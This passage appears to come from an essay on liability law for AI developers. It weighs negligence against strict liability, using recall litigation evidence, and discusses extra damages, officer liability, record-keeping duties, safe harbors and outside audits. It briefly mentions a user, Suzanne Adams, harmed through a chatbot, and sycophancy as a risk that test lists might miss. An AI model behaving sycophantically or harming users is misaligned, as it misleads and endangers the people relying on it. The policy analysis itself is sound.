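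*The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) found that recalls that followed lawsuits were on average four times larger than others, and that the vast majority involved more dangerous defects. These findings are as summarized in *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019) by the Center for Justice & Democracy, a group that campaigns to protect the right to sue.

These figures do not prove that the lawsuits caused the recalls. A dangerous defect in many cars injures more people, which makes both lawsuits and recalls more likely. The recall evidence also doesn't compare negligence with strict liability. People injured by defective cars often sue under product liability, though its design claims resemble negligence claims. The recalls are fairly good evidence that lawsuits expose hidden dangers, but the claim that negligence suits expose more of them than strict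 liability suits depends mainly on reasoning and on the evidence from medicine.

The difference may be small for AI, because under either rule a claimant who wants punitive damages has to investigate what the developer knew. The benefit to customers would also have come too late for Suzanne Adams, who could not have protected herself by choosing a different chatbot. Ramakrishnan adds that it would be unfair to make someone with a strong claim spend years proving carelessness so that the public can learn from it.

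Under any rule, the parties can settle and keep the documents secret, in which case the public learns little. Jacob and Shapira want judges to consider the public value of information before they approve secrecy.

### Proposed remedies

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on a developer that loses an injury case and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. In the example of the $1 million study, doubling the damages would raise the cost of skipping it under strict liability from $4 million to $8 million, so the $6 million study would again be worth running. Under negligence, doubling would have no effect, because a developer that owes nothing for skipping the study would still owe nothing. A legislature that kept the negligence rule would need to create a separate duty to investigate.

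Extra damages also do not deter a company that is already facing bankruptcy. For catastrophes, Ramakrishnan therefore suggests making directors and officers personally liable if the company had not hired independent investigators, or if it had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the disaster. Few executives could pay for much of the damage, but the threat to their own savings might make them more careful.

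Mandatory records would help with the narrower problem of companies that avoid creating evidence. A law could require developers to keep every released version of a model, its test results and a signed explanation of each release decision. A court can easily check whether a developer kept the model files, but not whether the explanation was candid, and engineers can discuss their doubts by telephone without leaving a written record. The law should therefore concentrate on material that an expert can test again later, such as the model files.

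A safe harbor would protect developers from some kinds of liability if they followed specified practices. In the trillion-dollar example, it could raise the developer's chance of escaping liability for the safer release from 30% to nearly 100%. That is a much stronger incentive than the hope of a sympathetic jury. But the victims would receive nothing, and developers would have little reason to do more than the rules specified. The rules could also go out of date quickly. A list of required tests written in early 2024 might well have left out sycophancy.

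A narrower safe harbor seems better. It could protect a developer only from punitive damages, and only if the developer promptly disclosed a bad result and acted on it. Victims would still receive compensation, and the developer would have less to fear from looking for problems.

Outside audits would take some testing decisions away from developers. Ramakrishnan would impose extra damages on developers that did not use such audits. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there only by agreement, so they have a reason not to upset the companies. Ramakrishnan concludes that changing liability law cannot fully correct developers' incentives, and that government officials or independent experts need legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. The General Motors case is a reason to keep lawsuits as well, because regulators already had the data and missed the defect.
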